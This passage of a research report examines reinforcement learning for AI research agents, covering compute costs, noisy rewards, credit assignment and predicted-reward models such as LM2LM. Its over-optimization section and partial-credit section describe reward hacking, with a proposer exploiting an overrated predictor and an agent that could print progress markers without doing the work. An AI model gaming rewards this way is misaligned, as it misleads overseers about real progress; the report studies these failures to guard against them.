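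With almost 5,000 attempts, GRPO did not match the best of 50 attempts by the untrained model. SDPO did better, but its best result during training came from about 160 times as many attempts as the untrained model had. The fairest comparison is between 50 attempts before training and 50 after, both without feedback. The average loss fell from 1.122 to 1.060, but the best loss fell only from 1.032 to 1.028. Training again improved the average much more than the best result, and the gain in the best result is small enough that it could be luck. The best loss improved more when the model saw its earlier results, from 1.038 to 1.023, but this too rests on only one set of 50 attempts before training and one after.

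The model also began repeating itself. By step 100, only about 10% of its proposals were new, even though Naihin and Fallah rewarded edits it had not tried before. Its word choices became more random over the full SDPO run, which fits Zou and colleagues' finding that varied wording can hide repetitive methods. When Naihin and Fallah added a tree search over proposals, GRPO's best result was better than SDPO's. They attribute this mainly to the search, not to what the model had learned.

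They also claim that their trained model surpassed Karpathy's agent, improving by 3.1% against 2.8%, but the two percentages are measured from different baselines. Karpathy's run lowered the loss from 0.998 to 0.970, and its starting loss was already better than any the RL-trained model achieved. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents running on an unchanged Claude Sonnet went from 0.995 to 0.978 on the same task. Hardware and setup differed, so the results can't be compared exactly. Within Naihin and Fallah's own setup, 39 single attempts by an untrained Claude Opus 4.6 produced a best loss of 1.015, so starting with a stronger model helped more than RL did.

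### Training on many problems

Si and colleagues trained on one prompt per task, which makes collapse easy because an idea that works once will work every time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of situations and got a better result in *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. In their system, MLE-Ideator, a proposer advises a separate coding agent when that agent gets stuck on a machine-learning contest. They trained the proposer, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 such moments from ten Kaggle contests. For each moment, the proposer suggested several ideas, and a fixed coding agent implemented them. An idea earned +1 if it improved the score, 0 if it did not or if the code failed, and −1 if it was in the wrong format.

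The researchers then tested the proposer on 51 other contests, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the coding agent. Scores ranged from 0, for the worst human entry, to 100, for the best. Each system ran three times per contest.

| Proposer | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after RL | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, untrained | 58.5 | 60.9 |

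RL raised the average score by 5.2 points and the best-of-three score by even more, 6.5 points. The trained 8-billion-weight model had a higher best-of-three score than the much more powerful Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Some of the benefit of having an adviser has nothing to do with ideas. In a control experiment on 22 easier contests, replacing the adviser with a fixed message telling the agent to keep improving its solution produced about half the gain from Claude's advice, raising the average from 69.7 to 75.0. This benefit cannot explain the effect of RL, however, because the coding agent could also ask the untrained Qwen3-8B for help.

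The proposer's ideas shifted toward the kinds that usually worked, but they stayed varied. Feature engineering (preparing more informative inputs for a model) grew from 13.4% of the ideas to 20.9%, while the largest category, changes to the training procedure, fell from 32.4% to 27.5%. The reward did nothing to encourage variety or ambition, since it was the same for a tiny improvement as for a huge one. The variety of the contests probably helped keep the ideas varied, because no single suggestion improves a thousand different situations. The categories are broad, though, and the proposer could have become more repetitive within each one.

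MLE-Ideator is the best evidence so far that RL on measured results can improve the best outcome on problems outside the training set. But it measures the best of three runs, which is much closer to an average than the best of 128 ideas, the measure on which Si and colleagues found no progress. Kaggle contests also reward skilled use of known methods more than the discovery of new ones.

Even this modest training run needed a lot of compute, because every reward required a full run of a machine-learning program. The researchers therefore chose contests whose solutions could usually run within 20 minutes and spread the work across 128 GPUs. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) addresses the same problem by penalizing the model for the time each experiment takes.

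## Slow, expensive and noisy feedback

Premise 2 is that scores are cheap and fast enough for RL. The experiments described so far kept costs down by using small models and short runs. Each score costs far more for research on larger models, and even an expensive score provides little information.

### What the experiments would cost

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Minhua Lin and colleagues calculate the compute needed to train a proposer entirely on real experiments. Each experiment in their example trains a language model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens, which takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The RL run updates the proposer 100 times. For each update, the proposer writes 8 proposals for each of 32 research situations.

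100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 experiments

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At their price of $14.208 per GPU-hour, the total is about $16.4 million, or $639 per experiment. A company that owns its GPUs may pay much less, but even at a quarter of the price, the rewards for this one RL run would cost about $4 million. TTT-Discover also made 25,600 attempts per problem, but they cost only about $500 in total. Timing a short GPU program takes almost no computation compared with training a language model.

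The compute each experiment needs depends heavily on the size of the target model, the model that the experiments try to improve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and if weights and tokens both grow tenfold, each experiment takes 100 times as much compute.

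| Weights in the target model | Training tokens | GPU-hours per experiment | Cost of 25,600 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 million | 0.8 billion | 0.45 | $164,000 |
| 486 million | 8 billion | 45 | $16.4 million |
| 4.9 billion | 80 billion | 4,500 | $1.6 billion |
| 49 billion | 800 billion | 450,000 | $164 billion |

Only the second row comes from Lin and colleagues. The others are scaled up or down from it, assuming that GPUs are equally efficient at every size. At these prices, developers can afford to compute rewards only with fairly small models, so the proposer's discoveries also have to work on larger models it never experimented on.

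More money cannot remove all the delay. The 256 experiments for one update can run at the same time, but ordinary GRPO needs all their results before it updates the policy and starts the next batch. If each experiment takes a week, 100 updates take almost two years.

### How little one score teaches

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If attempts pass with probability p, the average information per attempt is

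H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information at a 50% pass rate, but only about 0.08 bits at a 1% pass rate, because most attempts fail, as expected. At the lower rate, all 25,600 attempts together would carry about 2,070 bits, the size of a text file with some 260 characters. The model would also learn nothing from most GRPO groups, because all eight attempts would fail in 92% of them.

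A measured loss can carry more information than a pass/fail result, but random variation between runs limits how much. If the true gains and the random errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, each score carries half a bit, rising to about 3.3 bits if the gains are ten times as spread out as the errors.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than text prediction for the same amount of computation, and that the gap widens as tasks get longer. A model learning to predict text receives the right answer for every token. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. In RL on a long task, a model may write a million tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. Ord cites the writer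 Steve Newman, who points out that a model trained on month-long projects would receive only one bit for each month of work.

Ord also gives reasons this comparison might matter less than it seems. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it learns. Scores for partial success can provide more than one bit. And knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful for the task, whereas much internet text is of very little use.

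A reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), builds on this last point. Language models often improve dramatically within a few hundred or a few thousand RL updates, and sometimes within ten, which would be nearly impossible with text prediction. The post attributes this to the fact that the very few bits a reward provides all concern success at the task, while text prediction provides many bits about irrelevant details, which obscure the few that matter.

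As evidence for this, the post notes that RL works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, even though fine-tuning provides a signal at every token. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) found the same pattern on a Kaggle contest to predict which online requests for free pizza succeed. Fine-tuning a small model on the better half of its own attempts left its score at about 0.60, while RL raised the best score to 0.663. The post describes its explanation as speculative, but the success of RL on mathematics and code shows that counting bits is a poor way to predict how much a model will improve.

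The reply accepts one part of the pessimistic argument, which Dwarkesh Patel has also made. Because RL gets so few bits of information, it can move a model only a short way from its starting point, and the model must already succeed reasonably often, which is often not the case in research. RL can readily make a model more reliable at improvements it already finds one time in five, but it gets almost no signal about a discovery the model makes once in 10,000 attempts, and a research loop may need such discoveries most.

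In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare more RL with letting a model compute for longer when it answers. He estimated that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation at answering time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin, so this ratio may not hold for other models or tasks.

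### Which decision deserves the credit?

A research attempt that lasts three days may include a hundred decisions, such as which data to remove, which learning rate to try and when to abandon an idea. If the attempt ends in a lower loss, some of those decisions helped, some made no difference and some did harm. Telling them apart is known as the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every token the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage, so a success reinforces the mistakes along with the good choices.

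Over many attempts, the mistakes tend to cancel out, because a harmful choice appears more often in failures than in successes. But this takes more attempts as the number of decisions grows. Suppose 100 independent decisions affect the reward equally. Each one explains 1% of the variation in reward, which is a correlation of 0.1. With N attempts, the random error in a measured correlation is about 1/√N, so it takes about 400 attempts for the error to fall to half the correlation. With ten decisions, about 40 attempts would be enough. Longer research projects involve more decisions, so they need more attempts, and each attempt takes longer.

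*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the total time spent running code is proportional to the number of attempts in a group, times the number of steps per attempt, times the time needed to run the code at each step. A typical step on the paper's real Kaggle tasks takes 196 seconds, so a group of eight attempts with 20 steps each would need 8.7 hours of running time in total to produce only eight rewards.

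### How many repeats a result needs

Training the same model twice with different random starting weights or a different order of data gives slightly different losses, so a lower loss after a change may be due to chance. To check, a researcher can train several models with the change and several without it, and compare the average losses.

Let σ be the standard deviation between identical runs, and n the number of runs in each arm of the comparison. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, is

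SE = σ × √(2/n)

If the true gain equals σ, it is √(n/2) times the standard error, where n is the number of runs in each arm. This ratio reaches 2, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when n = 8, or 16 runs in total. For the 486-million-weight model of Lin and colleagues, 16 runs would cost about $10,200. A gain of σ/2 needs 32 runs in each arm, and a gain of σ/10 needs 800. These numbers are optimistic, because the measured difference will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

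RL does not need this much certainty for every reward. Suppose a proposer suggests one change with a true gain of σ and another with no effect, and the system tests each once. The useful change will get the better score 76% of the time. Training will favor the wrong change in the other 24% of cases, but over thousands of such comparisons it will favor the useful one on average. So developers may do better to use GPU time to test new proposals than to repeat tests of old ones. Lin and colleagues also adjust the size of their rewards based partly on how much the loss varies between repeated runs of the unmodified recipe.

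Repeated runs become essential when choosing which discovery to use in the successor's training. If a team tests 128 changes that do nothing, the best of them will on average look 2.6σ better than the unmodified code. A real improvement of 1σ could easily rank below it. Training for the best attempt makes the problem worse because it gives the most weight to the scores most likely to be lucky. Without repeats, a research loop could pass lucky results from one model to the next and record them as progress.

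### Why asynchronous training favors fast solutions

Developers can train asynchronously to avoid waiting for the slowest experiment. The system starts more programs than it needs and updates the policy as soon as enough have finished. Most of the training signal then comes from programs that finish quickly, because slow ones exceed the time limit or return results only rarely.

Yang and colleagues saw this happen on the pizza task. During training, the agent wrote faster and faster programs until it settled on a simple linear method that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. Slower methods scored higher, but the agent stopped trying them.

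In their analysis, the number of finished results from a method is inversely proportional to its running time. Suppose the policy chooses a one-minute method with an advantage of 0.2 as often as a ten-minute method with an advantage of 0.5. The system receives ten results from the fast method for each result from the slow one. The total push toward the fast method is therefore 10 × 0.2 = 2, compared with 0.5 for the slow method, even though the slow method is better.

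Yang and colleagues correct for this with duration-aware updates, which multiply each update by the running time of the program that produced it. The fast method now gets 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2 and the slow method gets 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5, which restores the correct ratio. On the pizza task, the agent then found slower and better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The correction raised the best scores by an average of 3.85% across tasks over ordinary proximal policy optimization.

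The correction cannot help a method that is too slow to finish within the time limit, because there is no result to multiply. It also does not reduce the compute that experiments need. The penalty on running time that Tian and Yang propose has the opposite effect from the correction, and both ideas can be reasonable. When two experiments are equally informative, a lab with limited GPUs should prefer the one that uses less compute. But the lab should choose the strength of that preference rather than accept the one that asynchronous training introduces by accident.

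### Partial credit

Yang and colleagues also reward programs that fail partway. Without this, a program that crashes while loading the data gets the same reward as one that trains a good model and then saves its predictions in the wrong folder. Their system works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the original small model adds up to seven print statements to the agent's program, to mark steps such as loading the data and training the model.
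2. The system runs the program and looks for those messages in its output.
3. A program that fails completely gets a reward of −10. Each message that appears adds 0.1.
4. A program that produces valid predictions gets its actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

A program that imports its packages, loads the data and then crashes therefore gets −9.8, slightly better than an immediate crash but much worse than any valid solution, so the agent gains little from collecting messages without solving the task. The copy stays frozen because an agent that wrote its own print statements could learn to print them without doing the work. Partial credit raised the best scores by an average of 22.06% over ordinary training, far more than the correction for running time. Without partial credit, some training runs never produced a valid solution to an image task.

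This kind of credit rewards progress toward a working program, which is easy to recognize. It would be much harder to recognize when an unsuccessful week of research had ruled out an important explanation.

### A small trained model against a large prompted one

With both corrections, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-weight model, on 12 Kaggle tasks. They compared it with Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received no training on the tasks but ran for 24 hours in AIDE, a system that searches through a tree of earlier solutions. The small model's best score was on average 22% better. It beat Claude on eight tasks and lost on three, and Claude produced no valid submission on the remaining task. Its scores ranged from 35% worse than Claude's on matching phrases in patents to 72% better on identifying leaves.

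Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence of how RL would compare with a current model. The test also favored the trained model in several ways. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, for one to three days on eight GPUs. They computed the reward on the same held-out data as the final score and reported the best of 128 attempts on those data. They also chose tasks on which the small model could already produce a valid submission. Claude's results varied widely between its three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

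The comparison shows that a few days of execution rewards can turn a weak model into a strong specialist on one problem, but not that the model became a better researcher in general. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Yang and colleagues left it to future work to train one agent on many tasks and test it on new ones.

### Making the tasks smaller

Another way to reduce the cost is to build tasks that run quickly. Zhou and colleagues found that dataset size accounts for most of the running time of Kaggle-style tasks. Deleting most of the data from an existing contest would make its leaderboard meaningless, because the human scores came from the full dataset. They therefore used language models to invent new contests.

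Their system, SandMLE, starts with a real task and keeps its basic structure but changes the subject. A contest to classify photos of animals might become one to classify damage to roads. A model creates a hidden rule for the correct labels, writes code to generate 50 to 200 examples, and adds noise such as blur. Several baseline methods then set the score thresholds for the reward. The system produced 848 synthetic training tasks from 60 real ones, and the average time to run a solution fell from 196 seconds to 14. The group of eight attempts that would take 8.7 hours on real tasks would take about 38 minutes on synthetic ones.

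Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on these tasks and tested them on 22 real Kaggle contests. They counted the contests in which a model's score would have earned a medal.

| Model | Medals before RL | Medals after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

The 30B model's relative improvement of 100% comes from winning medals in three more contests. When the researchers ran the same model in AIDE instead of the simpler setup used in training, it won three medals both before and after RL. In a third setup, it went from four medals to six. Medal counts rose in two of the three setups, so the training probably helped, but 22 contests are too few to say by how much.

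Small tasks also give noisy feedback. If a test set has 50 examples and a method gets 80% right, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. Because every attempt is scored on the same 50 examples, the reward can consistently favor a method that happens to suit them but would do worse on other examples. A dataset of 200 examples also cannot teach a model about problems that appear only in large training runs, such as sudden instability after several days.

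### Feedback in words

An error message contains much more information than a pass/fail reward. If a program stops because two tables have different numbers of rows, the message identifies the problem and often the line of code. SDPO, which did better than GRPO in Naihin and Fallah's autoresearch experiment, trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given such feedback. If the copy gives one line of the program a low probability, training can discourage that line and leave the rest alone. The feedback therefore helps with credit assignment as well as with the shortage of information.

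Written feedback can also help without a special algorithm. In half of their training prompts, Yang and colleagues gave the agent an earlier solution with its output, including training and test accuracy, and asked it to improve on that solution. This improved final scores on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 8%.

But the model has to understand the feedback. Yang and colleagues also asked their 3-billion-weight model to fix its own failed programs, and found that it had little ability to do so. A more capable model would benefit more, but even a very good one may not know why a promising idea failed to lower the loss when the code ran correctly. Such an experiment mostly produces a list of numbers, and any written explanation would be the model's own guess. Written feedback therefore helps most with bugs, for which unit tests already provide rewards using little compute, and least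 with the scientific question that the expensive experiment was meant to answer.

### Whether small-scale gains survive

The biggest possible saving comes from running experiments on a small model and applying the discoveries to a large one. A common formula for the loss of a language model helps to explain when this works:

L = ε + ζ/pᵃ + η/dᵇ

Here p is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The first term is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

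Suppose a discovery reduces ζ by 10%, and a is 0.5. In a model 100 times as large, the second term is one-tenth as big, so the discovery lowers the loss by only one-tenth as much. At any model size, though, it lowers the loss as much as having 23% more weights would. Such a discovery remains useful in larger models, but its effect on the loss is harder to detect. Other discoveries change a, the rate of improvement with size. These can look useless or harmful in a small model and become valuable in a large one, or the reverse.

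Researchers have made costly mistakes of this kind. Lourie and colleagues recount that an influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. Developers then trained several large models on too little data, until a 2022 study found that weights and data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details of method that matter most in small models, such as how long to warm up the learning rate.

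Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments can be reliable with enough tuning. They trained models with 4 to 34 million weights, fitted the formula to their losses, and tested its predictions on a model with 268 million. They found no usable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. A rough pattern appeared with 64 combinations, and the formula became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million.

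This is a serious problem for execution rewards that come from small training runs. A proposer's new architecture may score better only because it compensates for a badly chosen learning rate, and that benefit would disappear in a well-tuned large model. Thorough tuning would prevent this mistake but use up much of the compute saved by training small models. A model with 4 million weights trains in less than an hour on one GPU, but 256 such runs could take up to 256 GPU-hours, more than five times the compute for one run of the 486-million-weight model. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger sizes, so they recommend small experiments more for understanding how a method behaves than for predicting an exact loss.

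*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a success at a much larger scale, in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But it stresses that small experiments alone cannot establish whether such a prediction will hold, so someone has to check it at the larger scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until developers train them with a large amount of compute. Good and bad ideas tested on small models would then get the same score. The loss is more useful at small scale because it improves gradually.

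A practical compromise is to run most experiments on small models and repeat only the best on larger ones. At the prices above, 25,600 experiments with the 49-million-weight model would cost $164,000. Testing the 100 best proposals eight times each on the 486-million-weight model would add $511,000, for a total of about 4% of the original $16.4 million. But if the larger runs serve only as a final check, the proposer still learns only from the small ones. It would become good at improving 49-million-weight models, and the larger runs would only measure how much of that skill carries over to the larger model.

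## Using predicted results in place of experiments

Besides running smaller experiments, developers can make rewards affordable by skipping most experiments and having a model predict their results. Such a model is called a research world model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, put the cost of 16 predictions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at about $6.30, or 39 cents each. A typical experiment in their collection takes 42 GPU-hours and costs about $127. For the price of one real run, a developer could therefore score more than 300 proposals, if the predictions are good enough to train on.

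### How well models predict results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for predicting which of two research methods will perform better. Models read descriptions of competing methods from a conference paper, with the results left out, and predicted which method won on more of the paper's tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a program that searched for related papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77% on 1,585 pairs that included newer methods. An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the two methods swapped places. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so the 52% may understate GPT-4.1's ability before fine-tuning.

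Human experts also find this hard. On 45 pairs from language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times (48.9%), while the fine-tuned system was right 29 times (64.4%). The most important test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

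Wen and colleagues suggested using such a system as a reward model to train proposers. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan made a similar suggestion in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), after finding that cheaper fine-tuned models can match or beat leading models at comparing ideas. They had not yet measured how much this helps in practice.

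Picking the better of two published methods is a coarse test. RL on research needs an estimate of how much a particular change will improve a particular training setup. To study this problem, Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 experimental records from nine research environments, including the pre-training of small language models, RL on coding problems and the speed of a finished model. Each record describes a starting setup, a change to it, and the measured gain. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours. The predictor, usually Claude Opus 5, received no additional training. It was given past records in its prompt and predicted the gain from a change that was not among them.

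The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains. A value of 1 means the predictor put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than random.

| Environment | Without past records | With records from the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a 100-million-weight model | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pre-training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 |
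| Training a model on mathematics | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| RL on coding problems | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The average rose from 0.506 to 0.774. Records from other environments helped less. They raised the average across five pre-training environments from 0.63 to 0.73, and in two of the five the improvement was small enough to be chance.

Records of past changes can mislead when the starting setups differ. The Nanochat environment already used Muon, an optimizer that had helped in other environments. A simple statistical method that copies the results of the most similar past changes predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the loss by 0.018 bits per byte, but the variant made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 predicted that the loss would get worse by 0.035, presumably because the model could take the starting setup into account.

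For the 100-million-weight model, having records mattered more than which language model made the predictions. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models, and the weakest one with records had a slightly higher correlation (0.64) than the strongest one without them (0.62). Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for much longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89.

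The predictions are much better at ranking changes than at estimating the size of their effects. Even with records, the average error for the 100-million-weight model was 0.020 bits per byte, almost four times the standard deviation between identical runs, so a single real experiment is still far more precise than a prediction.

### Choosing which experiments to run

To help choose which experiments to run, a predictor only needs to rank them well. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) added a predictor to a research agent that could propose more solutions than it could run. The agent's score on a benchmark of machine-learning research rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments. With either version of the predictor, the agent took about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours without one.

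Wang and colleagues simulated a longer project on the 100-million-weight model. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available, and the predictor picked three to run and received their results before the next round. Compared with starting without records, starting with 244 records from the same environment improved the best gain by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other environments improved it by 11.6%.

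These figures come from five simulations that all drew on the same 231 changes, whose results the researchers had already measured, so no model had to think of a new idea. The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to produce the initial records. The 244 experiments from the same environment would have taken about ten times as much compute as the 24 the predictor chose, so it would make little sense to run them for this purpose alone. The records from other environments are more interesting, because a lab would already have them from earlier projects.

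### Training a proposer on predicted gains

A wrong prediction wastes one run when the predictor only chooses experiments, but when its predictions serve as rewards, the error also changes what the proposer will suggest next. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Minhua Lin and colleagues tried to use predicted rewards to run fewer experiments without letting such errors build up. Several of them also worked on the study by Wang and colleagues.

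The LM2LM method trains a proposer to find better ways of training small language models. The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol is the predictor, and the more powerful GPT-6 Astra is the builder, which turns proposals into working code. Each task specifies a type of language model, its size, its training budget and a standard training recipe. The proposer can change the architecture, the training objective or the optimizer settings, but not the model's size, the data or the amount of training. The researchers used 40 tasks for training and kept 10 for testing.

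1. The builder carries out 100 proposals from a prepared library of changes. Their measured gains become the predictor's first records.
2. The proposer reads a task and the results of up to eight earlier proposals, and writes eight new ones.
3. GPT-6 Sol reads each proposal along with the records and predicts its gain, which is the loss of the standard recipe minus the loss with the change.
4. The system divides the predicted gain by a typical spread for that task and limits the result to between −6 and 6, so that no task or extreme prediction dominates. A small bonus for less common kinds of change discourages diversity collapse. Proposals that repeat earlier ones rank below all new ones, and those that cannot run get −6.
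5. A variant of GRPO uses these rewards to update the proposer.
6. After updates 16, 40 and 64, the builder carries out some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, about 100 over the whole run. Their measured gains join the records, and training continues.

The predictor's weights never change, so it improves only because it has more records to draw on. The proposer also trains on partly simulated histories, in which earlier proposals come with predicted gains instead of measured ones.

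Over 96 updates, the proposer wrote about 24,600 proposals for training, and the builder ran 100 of them. With the initial 100, that made 200 real runs. These averaged 13.8 GPU-hours each, so running every proposal would have cost about $4.8 million at the paper's prices. The actual total was $56,100, excluding the cost of using GPT-6 Astra as the builder. About $39,200 of that went to the real runs, $16,100 to the GPUs that trained the proposer, and less than $900 to the predictions.

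### Results on new tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the proposer with four real training runs for each of 60 research situations involving ordinary language models. The gains in the table are in thousandths of a bit per byte. A negative gain means the change made the model worse.

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Share of harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
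| The same, with 300 records in the prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 records in the prompt | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

An average gain of 17.06 corresponds to a loss about 1.3% lower. After training, about half of the model's proposals lowered the loss by more than twice the standard deviation between identical runs, up from 22.5%. The method also worked in 18 situations involving diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one.

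Unlike the proposer that Si and colleagues trained on real results, this one improved its best proposals as well as its average, although "best" here means the best of four proposals rather than 128. The trained proposer also did better than GPT-6 Sol, the model that supplied its rewards. This is possible because recognizing a good change can be easier than thinking of one, and because the predictor had real records to draw on.

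Simple imitation did not work. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on all 300 recorded proposals lowered the average gain to −12.19, and fine-tuning it only on the proposals that had worked lowered the gain to −22.95.

The average hides large differences between types of model.

| Type of model tested | Situations | Untrained | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with records | After LM2LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −10.72 | 5.54 | −1.16 | 7.39 |
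| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.53 | 20.19 | 29.76 | 67.58 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −11.28 | −1.40 | 0.74 | −1.89 |
| Marin | 2 | −8.12 | 5.85 | 16.56 | 15.15 |

The trained proposer's overall result depends heavily on the Qwen3 tasks, where the standard recipe was easy to improve. These tasks make up a fifth of the situations but account for almost four-fifths of the total gain. Without them, the trained proposer averages 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, the trained proposer makes results slightly worse on average and loses to GPT-6 Sol with records in all 17 situations. The standard NanoChat recipe seems to leave little room for improvement, since no proposer's best of four averaged more than 1.23.

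To test whether the skill extends to an unfamiliar type of model, Lin and colleagues repeated the training without any Qwen3 tasks or records. The new proposer still averaged 53.72 on Qwen3, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other types, so it had learned more than recipes for the models in its training set. However, the test covers only 12 situations from two tasks. The Qwen3 models also used the same training data and tests as OLMo-3, which remained in the training set, so only the architecture and its standard recipe were unfamiliar.

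All the models in the test tasks had only 115 to 486 million weights. Changes that help small models can fail in larger ones, so the results do not show that the proposer could improve a model of its own size.

### Over-optimization of a predicted reward

A predictor that is accurate at the start of RL can become useless by the end, even if it does not change. Suppose it correctly predicts the results of nine kinds of change and badly overrates a tenth. If each kind makes up a tenth of the proposals, the predictor is right about 90% of them. But the overrated kind earns the highest rewards, so RL makes it more common. Once it makes up 80% of the proposals, the same predictor is right about only 20% of them. Researchers call it over-optimization when the predicted reward keeps rising while the real results stop improving or get worse. This is a form of reward hacking, but it can happen without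 the proposer intending to deceive.

Lin and colleagues trained a second proposer whose predictor kept only its first 100 records. They measured the predictor's pairwise accuracy, or how often it correctly ranks two proposals for the same situation. Random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was 0.72 after 16 updates but had fallen to 0.37 by update 128, so the predictor usually ranked the worse proposal higher. Of the proposals that training made more likely, 55% were below the real average of their group, up from 18% at the start. With fresh records, accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69.

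A change to the number of tokens that a NanoChat model processes before each weight update shows how this happened. The first 100 records contained no example of this change. The predictor gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, when the reward based on real runs would have been about −1.46. Without fresh records, the share of NanoChat training proposals that used the change grew from about 30% to 79% by update 64.

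In the main experiment, the share also grew at first, to 45%. But because the predictor rated the change so highly, the first set of real runs included seven proposals that used it, and five of the seven made the model worse. Once those results were in its records, the predictor lowered the reward to −1.66. The proposer then used the change less and less, and by update 64 it appeared in 8% of the NanoChat proposals.

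The improvement in accuracy came from the new records themselves. When the researchers scored the same proposals from update 96 with each set of records, accuracy was 0.46 with the old set and 0.61 with the new one.

Which proposals the builder ran also mattered. With the same number of real runs, choosing proposals at random lowered the final average gain from 17.06 to 10.84. Random choices missed the NanoChat change in the first round, so the proposer kept using it for longer. They also added a misleading record, in which an unusual replacement for part of the OLMo architecture happened to improve one training task by 1.43%. The predictor then began to reward this replacement everywhere. By the end, it made up 53% of the proposals for the OLMo test tasks, where it hurt performance on average.

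The main method shares the weakness shown in that second case. The builder runs each chosen proposal only once, on one task, so a lucky or atypical result can enter the records and affect thousands of later rewards. Running the top-rated proposals reduces the damage, because if the predictor starts to overrate a change, the next round of real runs will probably include that change.

### Learning from a predictor of equal strength

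LM2LM relied on a predictor and a builder that were both stronger than the model being trained. In a research loop, the strongest available model would have to train itself or its successor, so no stronger model could supply the predictions.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, tested WMRL, a method without this advantage. They trained two agents, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on Kaggle-style machine-learning contests. A frozen copy of each agent's starting model read the agent's solutions and predicted their scores. For about 10% of the groups of attempts, the system also ran the solutions and measured their real scores.

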